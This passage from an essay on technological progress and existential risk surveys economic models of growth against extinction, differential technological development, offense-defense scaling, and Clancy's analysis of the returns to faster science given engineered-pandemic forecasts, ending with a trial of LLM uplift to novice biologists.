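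An earlier version of the paper partly addressed this by letting the planner divide researchers between consumption technology and safety technology. In that version, faster population growth sped up progress by supplying more researchers of both kinds. Numerical estimates suggested that this did not raise cumulative risk and might lower it, because the planner moved research towards safety as the future became more valuable. But this planner chose the direction of research for the whole world, so Shulman's objection applies in full.

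A government considering a particular technology therefore cannot rely on the general result. It has to ask whether that technology would make the world safer or more dangerous if everything else arrived on schedule.

### Models that trade growth against extinction

Other economists have asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for becoming richer. In *Life and Growth* (2016), Charles Jones compares research to Russian roulette. In his model, a given percentage increase in technology always carries the same chance of catastrophe, but a society that stops inventing faces no further risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that the speed of progress therefore has no direct effect on cumulative risk, and the important decision is when to stop.

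If γ is above 1, the best plan is to stop advancing technology at a finite level, once slightly more consumption for ever no longer justifies the risk of getting it. Suppose each 1 per cent increase in technology carries a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. With γ = 1.5, people should stop when consumption reaches 36 times the level at which life is barely worth living. With γ = 2, they should stop at 11 times that level. In the simulation described above, consumption in 2024 is about nine times that level.

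Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this advice depends on ζ being exactly 1. If ζ were any lower, people could make the risk of a given advance as small as they liked by moving fast enough, and if it were any higher, they could do so by moving slowly enough. Either way, no level of technology would be the right place to stop for good. Existing dangers weaken the advice further, because stopping is not safe in a world that already has nuclear weapons.

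Jones later applied a similar approach to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*. According to its abstract, AI may speed up economic growth or cause human extinction (reproduced in jasoncrawford 2023, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth*). Faster, please! reports Jones's finding that even infinite wealth might not justify the danger if people care a lot about risk.

Extra consumption eventually adds almost nothing to a person's welfare when γ is above 1. This limits the risk people should accept, even if AI would make them infinitely rich if it did not kill them. If they already consume nine times the amount at which life is barely worth living, they should accept a risk of death of at most one in three when γ = 1.5, about 11 per cent when γ = 2, and about 1.2 per cent when γ = 3.

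Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer. Extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does, so if AI doubled everyone's lifespan and people valued the future as much as the present, the same reasoning could justify an extinction risk of up to one half. But these limits count only the welfare of the people who take the gamble. Anyone who also values the generations that extinction would prevent should accept much less risk.

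Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also study the tradeoff between growth and extinction risk, for AI powerful enough to transform the economy. They find that a typical person who rationally weighed the benefits and dangers would devote substantial resources to reducing extinction risk, and in some cases would prefer that nobody developed such AI. They conclude that current AI safety efforts are vastly insufficient.

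This is compatible with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result. A person could want technology in general to advance faster and still refuse a particular step that is too risky. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that their paper is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies, and much of the benefit they see in growth comes from bringing strict regulation forward. Growiec and Prettner's rational individual is as idealised as the single planner. That individual might prefer that nobody built the technology, but a company or country that expects its rivals to build it faces a different choice.

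## Judging whether safe technologies can be brought ahead of dangerous ones

Differential technological development is a policy that aims to bring protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. It is meant for choices that the result for technology as a whole cannot settle, such as whether a research council should fund a vaccine project or a new way of altering viruses.

### Why the order matters

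Bostrom proposed the policy in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He doubted that anyone could permanently stop a technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent states and limited surveillance. But governments can influence how fast each technology develops, and so which comes first. He wanted them to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and diagnostic tests, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. Research that helped attack and defence equally was neutral in his view, unless it gave a responsible country a lead over its enemies.

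Suppose a new weapon will become available in ten years and the defence against it in fifteen, and each year with the weapon but not the defence carries a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe. The five-year gap then carries a risk of about 5 per cent. If a government delays the weapon by three years and brings the defence forward by two, the gap disappears, even though the weapon still arrives. But if the government slows a science that both depend on, so that both arrive three years late, the gap is still five years.

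In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) expand Bostrom's proposal into a guide for funders and regulators. They look at how technologies affect one another's risks, and distinguish three kinds that reduce risk from those that increase it.

| Kind of technology | What it does | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Makes a harm more likely or more severe | A method for making a virus more contagious | Delay or halt it |
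| Safety | Makes a risky technology less dangerous to use | A weakened laboratory strain that cannot infect people | Have it ready before the risky technology spreads |
| Defensive | Limits the harm if something goes wrong | A vaccine or an air filter | Bring it forward |
| Substitute | Provides a similar benefit at lower risk | Solar power in place of coal | Make it cheap enough to replace the original |

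Substitutes such as cheap solar power are especially useful where coordination is poor, because people may adopt them out of self-interest.

Using the guide requires some ability to predict what a technology will do and to speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. They suggest that government funders, regulators, philanthropists and companies use the approach to find options, which still need a broader review. The peer-reviewed version, Sandbrink et al.'s *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach but gives much the same advice.

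### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea a political purpose in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He calls his version d/acc, for defensive acceleration, and the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. He wants technologies that make defence easier without giving a central authority more power. If clean air and quick vaccines can stop an outbreak, for example, officials have less reason to pursue people who spread the disease.

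Buterin divides defences into four areas. Physical defence includes food and power supplies that keep working when long supply chains fail. He thinks such failures would cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. Biological defence protects people from disease. Cyber defence protects computers from people everyone would agree are attackers, while information defence helps people who disagree about who is misleading whom. He admits that some technologies are hard to classify. He counts nuclear weapons as favouring attack but nuclear power as neutral.

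He advises funders to pay for specific defences and keep the designs open. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, does this for airborne diseases. It has supported air filters, cheap tests, vaccines, research on germ-killing ultraviolet light and software to detect early signs of an epidemic.

Buterin is much warier of military technology because a weapon that helps Ukraine defend itself today may serve a different purpose later. Calling it protective assumes that the government that controls it will keep using it for defense. The same concern counts against Bostrom's exception for responsible countries.

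Some AI safety researchers replied that human-level AI might be three years away and superhuman AI another three, too soon for the defences to be ready. Buterin found this the most compelling objection to his essay, so in *d/acc* (2025) he added two ways to slow dangerous work. One is to make people who use, offer or build AI liable for the damage it does, and perhaps also the owners of any equipment it hacks. Those owners would have a reason to secure their computers and laboratories.

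If liability were not enough, Buterin would require industrial AI chips to stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission each week. Withholding permission could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The same signatures would authorise every chip, so nobody could secretly exempt a military's chips. He regards both measures as temporary, since a laptop can probably do what a supercomputer could five years earlier. A pause would be worthwhile mainly if people used it to build defences.

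Many of those defences are public goods, so they need funding that markets will not provide. Buterin has worked on quadratic funding, in which a matching fund rewards broad support more than large gifts. Under the usual formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it gets $100.

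The formula measures how many people value a project, but not the harm it may do to others. Buterin points out that a completely neutral version would fund both sides of a war. When he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, many participants hated the idea. So a funder using the formula still has to decide separately which projects are safe.

*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* raises the further difficulty that the approach depends on people choosing to build only technologies that meet its criteria. Others would have to keep rewarding that choice with approval long after the movement's founders had died. Shared ideals may not last that long if money and rivalry push people to abandon them. Liability is more promising in this respect because it also affects companies that do not share the ideals.

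### Von Neumann's objection

The mathematician John von Neumann (1955) argued in *Can We Survive Technology?* that people could not separate useful from harmful technology for long. He thought the world had become "undersized and underorganized". Industrial societies had once been able to expand into more territory to absorb the tensions that technology created, but its effects now reached across the Earth. He thought every technology was directly or indirectly beneficial, but that the consequences tended to make the world less stable.

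*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) quotes John von Neumann's case against selectively controlling technology. He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together everywhere that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Because the sciences depend on one another, permanently suppressing one harmful technology would require ending all technological progress, and he could hardly imagine modern civilisation accepting that. A passage on the wiki page *Can We Survive Technology* adds that the more useful a technique could be, the more destabilising it can also be.

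According to *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, von Neumann saw no safeguard except a long series of small, correct decisions.

Von Neumann's own figures leave more room for differential development than his conclusion suggests. He thought secrecy could keep military science separate for perhaps five years, and that any division between useful and harmful subjects would probably disappear within ten. In the example of the weapon and its defence, a five-year delay would cover the whole gap between them. Clancy similarly replies that a few years of differential development could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society. Von Neumann's argument is much stronger against withholding a weapon for ever, which would be necessary if no defence were possible.

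### Vaccine research

Even research that looks protective, such as work on vaccines, can produce dangerous knowledge. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that they had accidentally made a deadlier mousepox virus. They had added a mouse gene that turned out to weaken the immune response, and the altered virus killed even many vaccinated mice. Readers immediately wondered whether a similar change would make smallpox deadlier.

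A Canadian team later rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail for about $100,000. The researchers hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, but critics objected that their methods would also help someone rebuild smallpox. Both cases support von Neumann's view, since in each an experiment with a protective purpose also produced dangerous knowledge.

Messenger-RNA vaccines support Sandbrink and colleagues' argument better. They give the body instructions for making a harmless part of a virus. Manufacturers can work from the virus's genetic sequence without growing the virus, and the vaccines cannot spread from person to person. In the table's terms, they are both a defence and a substitute for a riskier way of making vaccines.

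A funder can support messenger-RNA vaccines and refuse to pay for experiments that make viruses deadlier, even though both belong to vaccine research. Von Neumann was right that a whole field contains both useful and harmful techniques, but people can often separate them project by project. This is harder when the danger is unforeseen, as in the mousepox experiment, where the scientists did not expect the result that made their work dangerous. A funder therefore needs the right to review a project again if it produces unexpected results, before anyone publishes them.

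### Machines that synthesise DNA

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA from a sequence in a digital file. Researchers use it to make tests, vaccines and laboratory materials, but a bioterrorist could use it to make parts of a virus. Buterin noted in 2023 that someone could already design a sequence, send it to a laboratory and receive the DNA within five days.

The same DNA synthesiser can be used for good or harm, so funding good synthesisers instead of bad ones is not an option. The danger depends on what a customer orders. Screening software is a safety technology because it can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and refer a match to a person. In 2009, an industry group of DNA suppliers agreed to screen orders. But the protection is still weak. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers,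 36 shipped the DNA.

Benchtop synthesisers, which a laboratory can buy and run itself, make the timing more important. A supplier with poor screening can quickly improve its software, but recalling thousands of machines from their owners is much harder. A government could therefore require reliable, tamper-resistant screening before companies sell powerful benchtop models. This would delay a dangerous feature of the technology while keeping most of its benefits.

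### Technologies that people have restrained

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object from the opposite side. They think existential risk studies wrongly treats technological development as unstoppable, and so gives too little thought to stopping it. Someone who believes development can't be stopped will see differential development as the most anyone can achieve.

Cremer and Kemp's criticism of the field's definitions helps explain the neglect. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would belong in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree. They also want the public to deliberate on decisions about such risks, because the people who study them are a small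 and unrepresentative group. The same concern applies to differential development, which gives someone the power to decide which technologies count as dangerous.

There are several examples of restraint:

- In 1995, states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before armies had come to rely on them.
- Scientists announced the first sheep cloned from an adult cell in 1997. Many countries then banned the cloning of human babies, and nobody has since produced convincing evidence of a cloned person.
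- The United States tested nuclear explosions for digging harbours and releasing natural gas, but gave up on the idea in the 1970s.
- After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, a court sent him to prison for three years. Other scientists widely condemned the experiment and did not rush to copy it.

These cases show that a particular technology can be stopped without ending all progress, because physics and biology continued to advance. They do not show that governments can stop any technology they like, since most people had little to gain from cloning a baby, ordinary explosives could dig a harbour, and armies had other weapons. Scientists also kept cloning animals, so the restraint applied more to cloning people than to the knowledge behind it.

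Buterin thinks slowing technology can work in some cases, such as nuclear non-proliferation, but not for ever, because whoever cheats most will get ahead. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports his argument. For a technology with great military value, a funder should therefore expect restraint to gain time, and should have in mind a defence that could be ready before restraint fails.

### How the balance shifts as investment grows

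Even if a defence arrives first, an attacker can invest in ways around it. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe use simple models of ground invasions and attacks on software to study what happens when both sides invest more in a conflict. In both cases, growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

In a ground war, a small army cannot guard a long border, so somewhat larger armies on both sides may help the invader, who can choose where to attack. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, extra invaders are less useful because room at the front is limited.

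A simple example shows why the same can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten serious flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. The defenders repair every flaw they find, and the attackers succeed if they find at least one that the defenders missed. If each side has the same chance, p, of finding any given flaw, the attackers' chance of success is

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰.

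Attackers succeed about 39 per cent of the time when each side finds only 5 per cent of the flaws, and 94 per cent of the time when each finds half. When each finds 99 per cent, attackers succeed only about 9 per cent of the time, because hardly any flaws remain.

Missile defence can work the other way. If interceptors stop 90 per cent of missiles and an attacker fires ten, at least one gets through about 65 per cent of the time. If the attacker fires 100 and the defender has ten times as many interceptors, each missile still has a 10 per cent chance of getting through, but at least one almost certainly will. Interceptors are also used up when fired, unlike a software repair, which keeps working against later attacks.

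In biological defence, a separate vaccine for each new virus resembles an interceptor, because an attacker can switch to another virus. Cleaner indoor air is more like a repair, since it reduces the spread of many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified. It does little against diseases that spread in other ways.

Funding both sides equally would also be a mistake while growth favours attackers. In the software example, if attackers find half the flaws but defenders find 95 per cent, the attackers' chance of success drops from 94 to 22 per cent. Defenders could gain that advantage by searching the program before its release, when outsiders cannot see it.

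### Technologies that improve coordination

Vaccines and air filters protect people without making them more willing to cooperate, but other technologies make it easier for rivals to reach or keep an agreement. Flint gives the second kind too little weight in the argument about a dis-coordinated humanity.

Reconnaissance satellites are a good example. By the early 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each photograph the other's missile sites from space without permission. Their 1972 agreement on strategic weapons relied on this ability, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's means of checking compliance. The agreement limited missile launchers, which each side could count in satellite photographs, but not the number of warheads, which the photographs didn't show.

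Better monitoring can change what a government does without making it more trustworthy. Suppose a government gains 20 units if it breaks a treaty undetected but loses 100 if its rivals catch it. On average, it benefits from cheating only if the chance of detection is below one in six. If satellites raise that chance from 10 to 50 per cent, the same selfish government will do better by complying.

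Secure communication helps when rivals might otherwise misread each other. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode Khrushchev's first long message proposing a settlement. The direct line between Washington and Moscow, which opened the following year, gave leaders a faster way to explain a false alarm or an accident.

Some recent proposals apply AI to similar problems. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research group Forethought suggest speeding up the development of AI systems that improve forecasting, help parties negotiate and check whether they keep their agreements. An AI negotiator might search thousands of possible bargains for one that both sides prefer over conflict. A trusted system might inspect secret information and report only whether a state had complied. The signatories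 of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools with a related purpose.

Buterin recommends tools that combine many people's judgements. Prediction markets let people bet on future events, and the prices serve as forecasts. Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, displays a correction only if people with different political views rate it as helpful. He has also proposed deep funding, in which human jurors compare two projects at a time by value and competing AI models extend those judgements to thousands of other projects. He prefers such narrow questions because people answer broad ones badly. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000 or 200,000 of them.

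In the illustrative formula, a tool that raised coordination, c, from 90 to 95 per cent would halve the term d(1 − c), whatever weapons existed. Technology can therefore reduce the danger from power that people already have. Similarly, Sandbrink and his co-authors see merit in defining technology broadly enough to include the design of institutions in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*.

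How much these tools would raise c is uncertain. Satellites and direct communication helped when governments wanted an agreement, but New START expired even though both were available. The AI negotiation tools have not been tested between hostile states with vital interests at stake. A government may also reject a fair bargain that a machine finds, or refuse to trust a machine built by its rival.

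Each tool also has harmful uses. A satellite that counts missiles can help plan a strike against them. Secure messages can hide a coup or a terrorist plot, and an aggressor can use a good forecast to learn when its neighbour is weakest. Someone who has bet on a disaster in a prediction market may profit by causing it. An AI negotiator could manipulate the other side on its owner's behalf. As in the model of the AI race, rivals who learn how close they are to each other may take more risks.

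Better coordination within one group can endanger everyone else, since a well-organised army is more capable of conquest than a divided one. A tool deserves support as a coordination technology if it helps potential enemies make and keep agreements on terms that both sides can check.

### Checks before and after funding

A decision-maker considering a protective technology can begin with five checks:

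1. Examine the particular project instead of its field. Ask what a hostile reader could do with the results, and what materials or skills that person would still need.
2. Estimate when the danger and the defence would each arrive without the project, and how the project would change the gap between them.
3. Date the defence from when enough people will have it, not from its discovery.
4. Ask who would gain if attackers and defenders both had ten times the resources. Prefer defences that cover many forms of attack and do not have to win every time.
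5. Find out who will control the technology, and whether it would still be safe under a worse government or a careless company.

These checks will sometimes conflict. Secrecy may keep a programme's dangerous details from terrorists but also prevent outsiders from seeing that its purpose has changed. In such a case, giving independent inspectors access to the work is better than publishing everything or keeping it all secret.

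The answers can also change after the work begins. One warning sign is that researchers start creating new threats to test defences against them. If a vaccine team proposes to make a virus more contagious, its funder should treat this as a new and riskier project. Other signs are a sudden refusal to admit inspectors, and the technology becoming cheaper or requiring less skill to use before its safeguards are reliable.

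Rivals may also respond to a defence by building more weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972, partly because each feared the other might strike first if it could block the retaliation. The United States left that treaty in 2002, and in 2018 President Putin presented several new Russian nuclear weapons as an answer to American missile defences. A comparable sign in asteroid defence would be a permanent fleet of nuclear interceptors when astronomers had found nothing for it to deflect.

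## A worked case: faster science and engineered pandemics

A funder can apply these checks to a single project, but some grants speed up science in general. The economist Matt Clancy studied such grants as a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy. These grants might pay for trials of different ways to award research money, for new kinds of research organisation, or for a team that repeats important experiments. If the grants work, they make people richer and healthier, but they may also bring forward a discovery that lets small groups engineer deadly viruses. Without the grants, the discovery might have come after AI had removed that threat, and some deaths from those viruses might have been avoided.

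### What the model counts

Clancy compares a world in which science carries on as usual with one in which it pauses for a year. The difference in total human welfare is the value of a year of science. He assumes that a year gained by making science more efficient would be worth about the same.

He counts two benefits, income and health. He attributes about one percentage point of yearly economic growth to new technology, and a quarter of that to science. The quarter is partly a guess, because nobody knows how much inventors would slow down without new science, though about 24 per cent of patents cite a scientific article directly and many more build on patents that do. On his figures, losing a year of science would leave incomes 0.25 per cent lower in every later year. He also credits science with about 56 per cent of the steady rise in life expectancy.

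These benefits arrive slowly. He estimates that science takes 20 years to become technology, which takes another 54 years to reach the average person in the world. An engineered virus released in one country, however, could spread everywhere within weeks or months. In his model, the danger therefore begins after 15 years and the benefits after 74.

Clancy's time of perils begins when many more people can engineer viruses, which adds to everyone's risk of death each year. In his main model, science brings this period forward but does nothing to end it. The period ends only when the world changes so much that past trends are no longer a guide, for example because of very advanced AI. He puts the chance of this at 2 per cent a year. The situation is the same as in the earlier example, where safety arrived on a fixed date and faster progress raised the risk.

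### A parent's choice

Clancy introduces the model with a parent whose child will be born just as the dangerous period begins. The parent could delay the danger for one year by pausing science. The child will live too early to benefit from that year of science, but the grandchild will benefit.

Let r be the added risk of death in each dangerous year. If the child dies, the grandchild will never be born, so an extra year of danger means an expected loss of 2r lives.

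The gain to the grandchild has two parts:

- Income. In the model, a year of healthy life is worth as much as raising the incomes of 200 people by 1 per cent for a year. On that scale, an income 0.25 per cent higher makes each year of life about 0.125 per cent better.
- Health. World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by 0.338 years annually. Without the 56 per cent of one year's rise that comes from science, it would have been about 72.6 years. The grandchild's life is therefore about 0.26 per cent longer.

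The parent should let science continue if

2r < 0.125% + 0.26%,

which means that r must be below about 0.19 per cent a year. Clancy rounds this to 0.2 per cent and thinks the true limit is probably between 0.1 and 0.4 per cent.

If the parent also cares about a great-grandchild, an extra year of danger threatens three lives and the benefits reach two people, so the limit rises to about 0.26 per cent. Caring about later generations strengthens the case for science as long as its benefits last and the danger cannot end humanity.

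### The forecasting tournament

Clancy relies on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, to estimate the size of the danger. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had done unusually well at predicting short-term events, and 80 experts, 14 of whom specialised in biological risk.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, either superforecasters or experts, and later in teams that mixed the two. Finally, they saw other teams' arguments and could revise their forecasts again. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so the organisers also rewarded some participants for predicting what others would say.

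One question asked for the probability that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The median answers at the end were:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Biological-risk experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in the tournament as a whole, despite months of argument.

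Eight of the 14 experts were graduate students, according to Williams, who wrote up the biological questions with the organisers. The organisers had recruited partly through groups concerned with existential risk, and they expected these experts to be more worried than typical biosecurity specialists.

The extinction figures have even weaker support. The organisers feared that discussing how to exterminate humanity might spread dangerous ideas, so they asked about extinction only in separate surveys, without written arguments. Seven biological-risk experts completed the final survey. Their median estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen would cause extinction by 2100 was 1 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent for the superforecasters.

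### Turning forecasts into yearly risks

The superforecasters' answers imply that the chance of such a pandemic is about 0.04 per cent a year until 2030 and 0.06 per cent from then until 2050. The experts' answers imply a rise from 0.18 to 0.35 per cent. Clancy reads this as weak evidence that a more dangerous period is coming, since the changes are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters.

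He then fits his model to the forecasts, with a sudden rise in danger around 2037 or 2038. To convert pandemics into deaths, he assumes that one killing between 1 and 10 per cent of humanity kills 2 per cent on average, and that a larger one that humanity survives kills 20 per cent. The added risk of death is 0.0021 per cent a year on the superforecasters' figures and 0.0385 per cent on the experts'. He compares these risks to repeating the Covid deaths of 2021 every 48 years and every two and a half years, respectively.

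Extinction is a small part of the experts' pandemic forecast, but it accounts for more than half of their added risk because it would kill everyone. The larger of his two estimates therefore depends heavily on seven people's answers.

### If civilisation cannot end

Clancy measures the return on science against the good done by giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He calculates it with two models of health. In the simpler one, pausing science permanently slows population growth. The more realistic one has a fixed number of births and makes further gains in health harder.

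| Danger assumed | Return, simpler model | Return, realistic model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 331 times | 69 times |
| Superforecasters' figures | 326 times | 68 times |
| Experts' figures | 239 times | 48 times |

He estimates the return at roughly 70 times the benchmark in his summary and settles on about 60 in his final discussion. The benefit to any one person is tiny, but billions of people receive it over many decades.

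The returns fall to zero when the added risk of death reaches about 0.15 per cent a year in the simpler model and 0.13 per cent in the realistic one, both close to the limit in the parent's calculation. At about that level, engineered diseases would kill half of humanity every 320 years, or 1 per cent of it every six and a half years. Even the experts' forecast is only about a third of the lower limit.

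This explains why a funder might want to speed up science despite the danger. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, Clancy imagines spending $1 billion a year to make the world's $360 billion of science more effective by 10 per cent, a figure he says he made up. That would be like adding $36 billion of research, which would produce about $2.5 trillion of social value a year at a return of $70 per dollar.

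When the danger begins makes little difference. If it began next year instead of in 15 years, the return in the simpler model would fall from 239 to 227 using the experts' figures, and would barely fall using the superforecasters'.

The 2 per cent yearly chance of a transformed world matters more. It gives the present world a 22 per cent chance of lasting the 74 years until the benefits arrive. If the yearly chance were 5 per cent, that figure would fall to about 2 per cent. The first years of danger would lose much less weight, since the chance of reaching year 15 would fall from 74 to 46 per cent. Someone who expects AI to transform the world soon should therefore trust the large returns less, because most of them arrive only if the present world lasts longer than that person expects.

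### If civilisation can end

Extinction would also destroy whatever good future might have followed the transformation. Clancy estimates a yearly extinction risk during the time of perils of one in 625,000 using the superforecasters' figures and one in 4,375 using the experts', which is about 140 times as high. The first estimate is about 1.4 times the limit on natural extinction risk given earlier, one in 870,000, and the second is about 200 times that limit.

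His results make it possible to work out how valuable the future must be for the danger to outweigh the benefits. Take the welfare of everyone alive today over one year as the unit. In the realistic model, the income and health benefits of a year of science are worth about 0.030 of a unit on the superforecasters' figures, or 11 days of the world's present welfare. On the experts' figures they are worth about 0.021, or eight days. Bringing the dangerous period forward by a year adds one year of extinction risk. The benefits and the danger therefore balance when

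value of the future × yearly extinction risk = benefits of a year of science.

Using the superforecasters' figures, science should pause only if the future is worth at least 0.030 × 625,000, or about 19,000 years of present welfare. Using the experts' figures, the threshold is 0.021 × 4,375, or a little over 90 years. Clancy's exact answers are 18,967 and 95 years. His simpler health model raises them to about 91,000 and 472 years.

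Most people would probably value the rest of human history at more than 95 years of present welfare. Even a cautious reader who trusts the experts should then prefer to slow science down, unless faster science also reduces the danger. It is much less obvious that the future is worth 19,000 years. Clancy mentions that the economist Tyler Cowen has said he expects humanity to last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. The future's value also depends on how rich people are. If they were ten times as rich as today, each year would count for a little over two present years.

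Discounting the future can change whether a pause is worthwhile. Suppose the population stays constant, incomes grow by 1 per cent a year, and each year counts for 0.2 per cent less than the one before, a rate used in an earlier Open Philanthropy report. The future is then worth about 1,750 years of present welfare, enough to favour a pause on the experts' forecasts but not on the superforecasters'. Without discounting, even very unlikely futures can dominate the calculation. A one in a trillion chance of a population a billion times larger that lasts for a billion years is worth a million years of present welfare, enough to favour a pause on either group's forecasts.

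The superforecasters' break-even value is also too high for existential risk as defined here, because the survey counted a pandemic as extinction only if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. Clancy says he wants to include a permanent collapse of civilisation, but the survey answer he uses excludes it. The superforecasters put the chance of an engineered pandemic killing at least 10 per cent of humanity by 2100 at 0.85 per cent, 85 times their figure for extinction. If one in ten of those disasters ended civilisation for good, the risk would be roughly nine times as high, and the break-even value would fall to about 2,000 years.

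### Whether science would shorten the danger

The calculation changes if science can end the time of perils as well as start it. Clancy thinks this is likely because research tends to shift toward threats to health. American government funding for diseases is roughly in line with the number of deaths each one causes. The institute responsible for infectious diseases received large budget increases after the AIDS epidemic began and again when officials feared bioterrorism. Scientists started more clinical trials for Covid than one would expect from its potential death toll.

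The forecasts also imply that the danger will eventually decline. After removing the effect of a possible transformation by AI, Clancy finds that the experts expect the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic to fall from 0.41 per cent in 2030–2050 to 0.13 per cent later in the century. The superforecasters expect it to fall from 0.06 to 0.05 per cent. These figures don't show how much of the decline either group attributes to science.

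However, faster science shortens the dangerous period only if the funder's improvements last long enough to speed up science during the period itself, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result. If a grant only brings every discovery forward by one year, the period starts and ends a year early and lasts as long as before.

The response to Covid also came after the virus had spread. A similar response would help only if the first engineered pandemic were survivable, which both groups consider much more likely than extinction.

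Better science could also make the dangerous period safer without shortening it. In the model the period lasts 50 years on average, so a reform that started it a year earlier would add about 2 per cent to the total danger and would have to make every later year about 2 per cent safer to compensate. Clancy estimates that a year of science reduces ordinary risks of death by only about 0.26 per cent.

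### Which forecasters to believe

Clancy thinks there is a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers, and so perhaps understood the opposing arguments best, tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. The people most worried about AI also gave much higher estimates for disasters such as asteroid impacts, which suggests that they are generally pessimistic. He also cites a study in which experts forecast biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, but only one happened.

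Later results have weakened the argument from track records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts performed about equally well on the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Participants who gave high estimates of extinction had not done noticeably worse than those who gave low ones.

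Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent. But they expected too much progress in clean hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Underestimating AI matters for biology because AI could teach people skills that now take years to learn.

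Fast progress in AI also means that the knowledge needed to engineer a pandemic may already be in published papers, and AI would only have to make it usable. Pausing biology would then reduce income and health without delaying the danger. Clancy gives this a 50 per cent chance if the experts are right about the risk. He also gives a 50 per cent chance that faster science can reduce the danger of extinction. He multiplies 25 per cent by a half and a half again, and concludes that there is about a 6 per cent chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction.

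Clancy acknowledges that even a small chance of a very large loss can outweigh the benefits of faster science. On the figures from his realistic model, a 6 per cent chance that faster science brings the experts' estimated extinction risk would cancel those benefits if the future were worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare. That calculation leaves out the equally likely case in which the experts are right but faster science reduces the danger. Clancy declines to combine his odds with a value for the future because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience.

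### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested directly whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use large language models (AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language) from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual filters for dangerous requests.

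The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no instructions and had to identify the right materials themselves. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

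The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real benefit. With so few successes, it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also got further through most of the procedures. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone work teaches manual skills better than text.

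Specialists and superforecasters in a companion survey had expected much more success. They predicted that 27 per cent of the people with language models would succeed, compared with 12 per cent of those without, and so overestimated both the beginners' ability and the help they would get from AI. The tournament's participants, by contrast, had underestimated AI in mathematics. An AI system can pass a difficult examination and still be unable to teach a beginner to keep cells alive.

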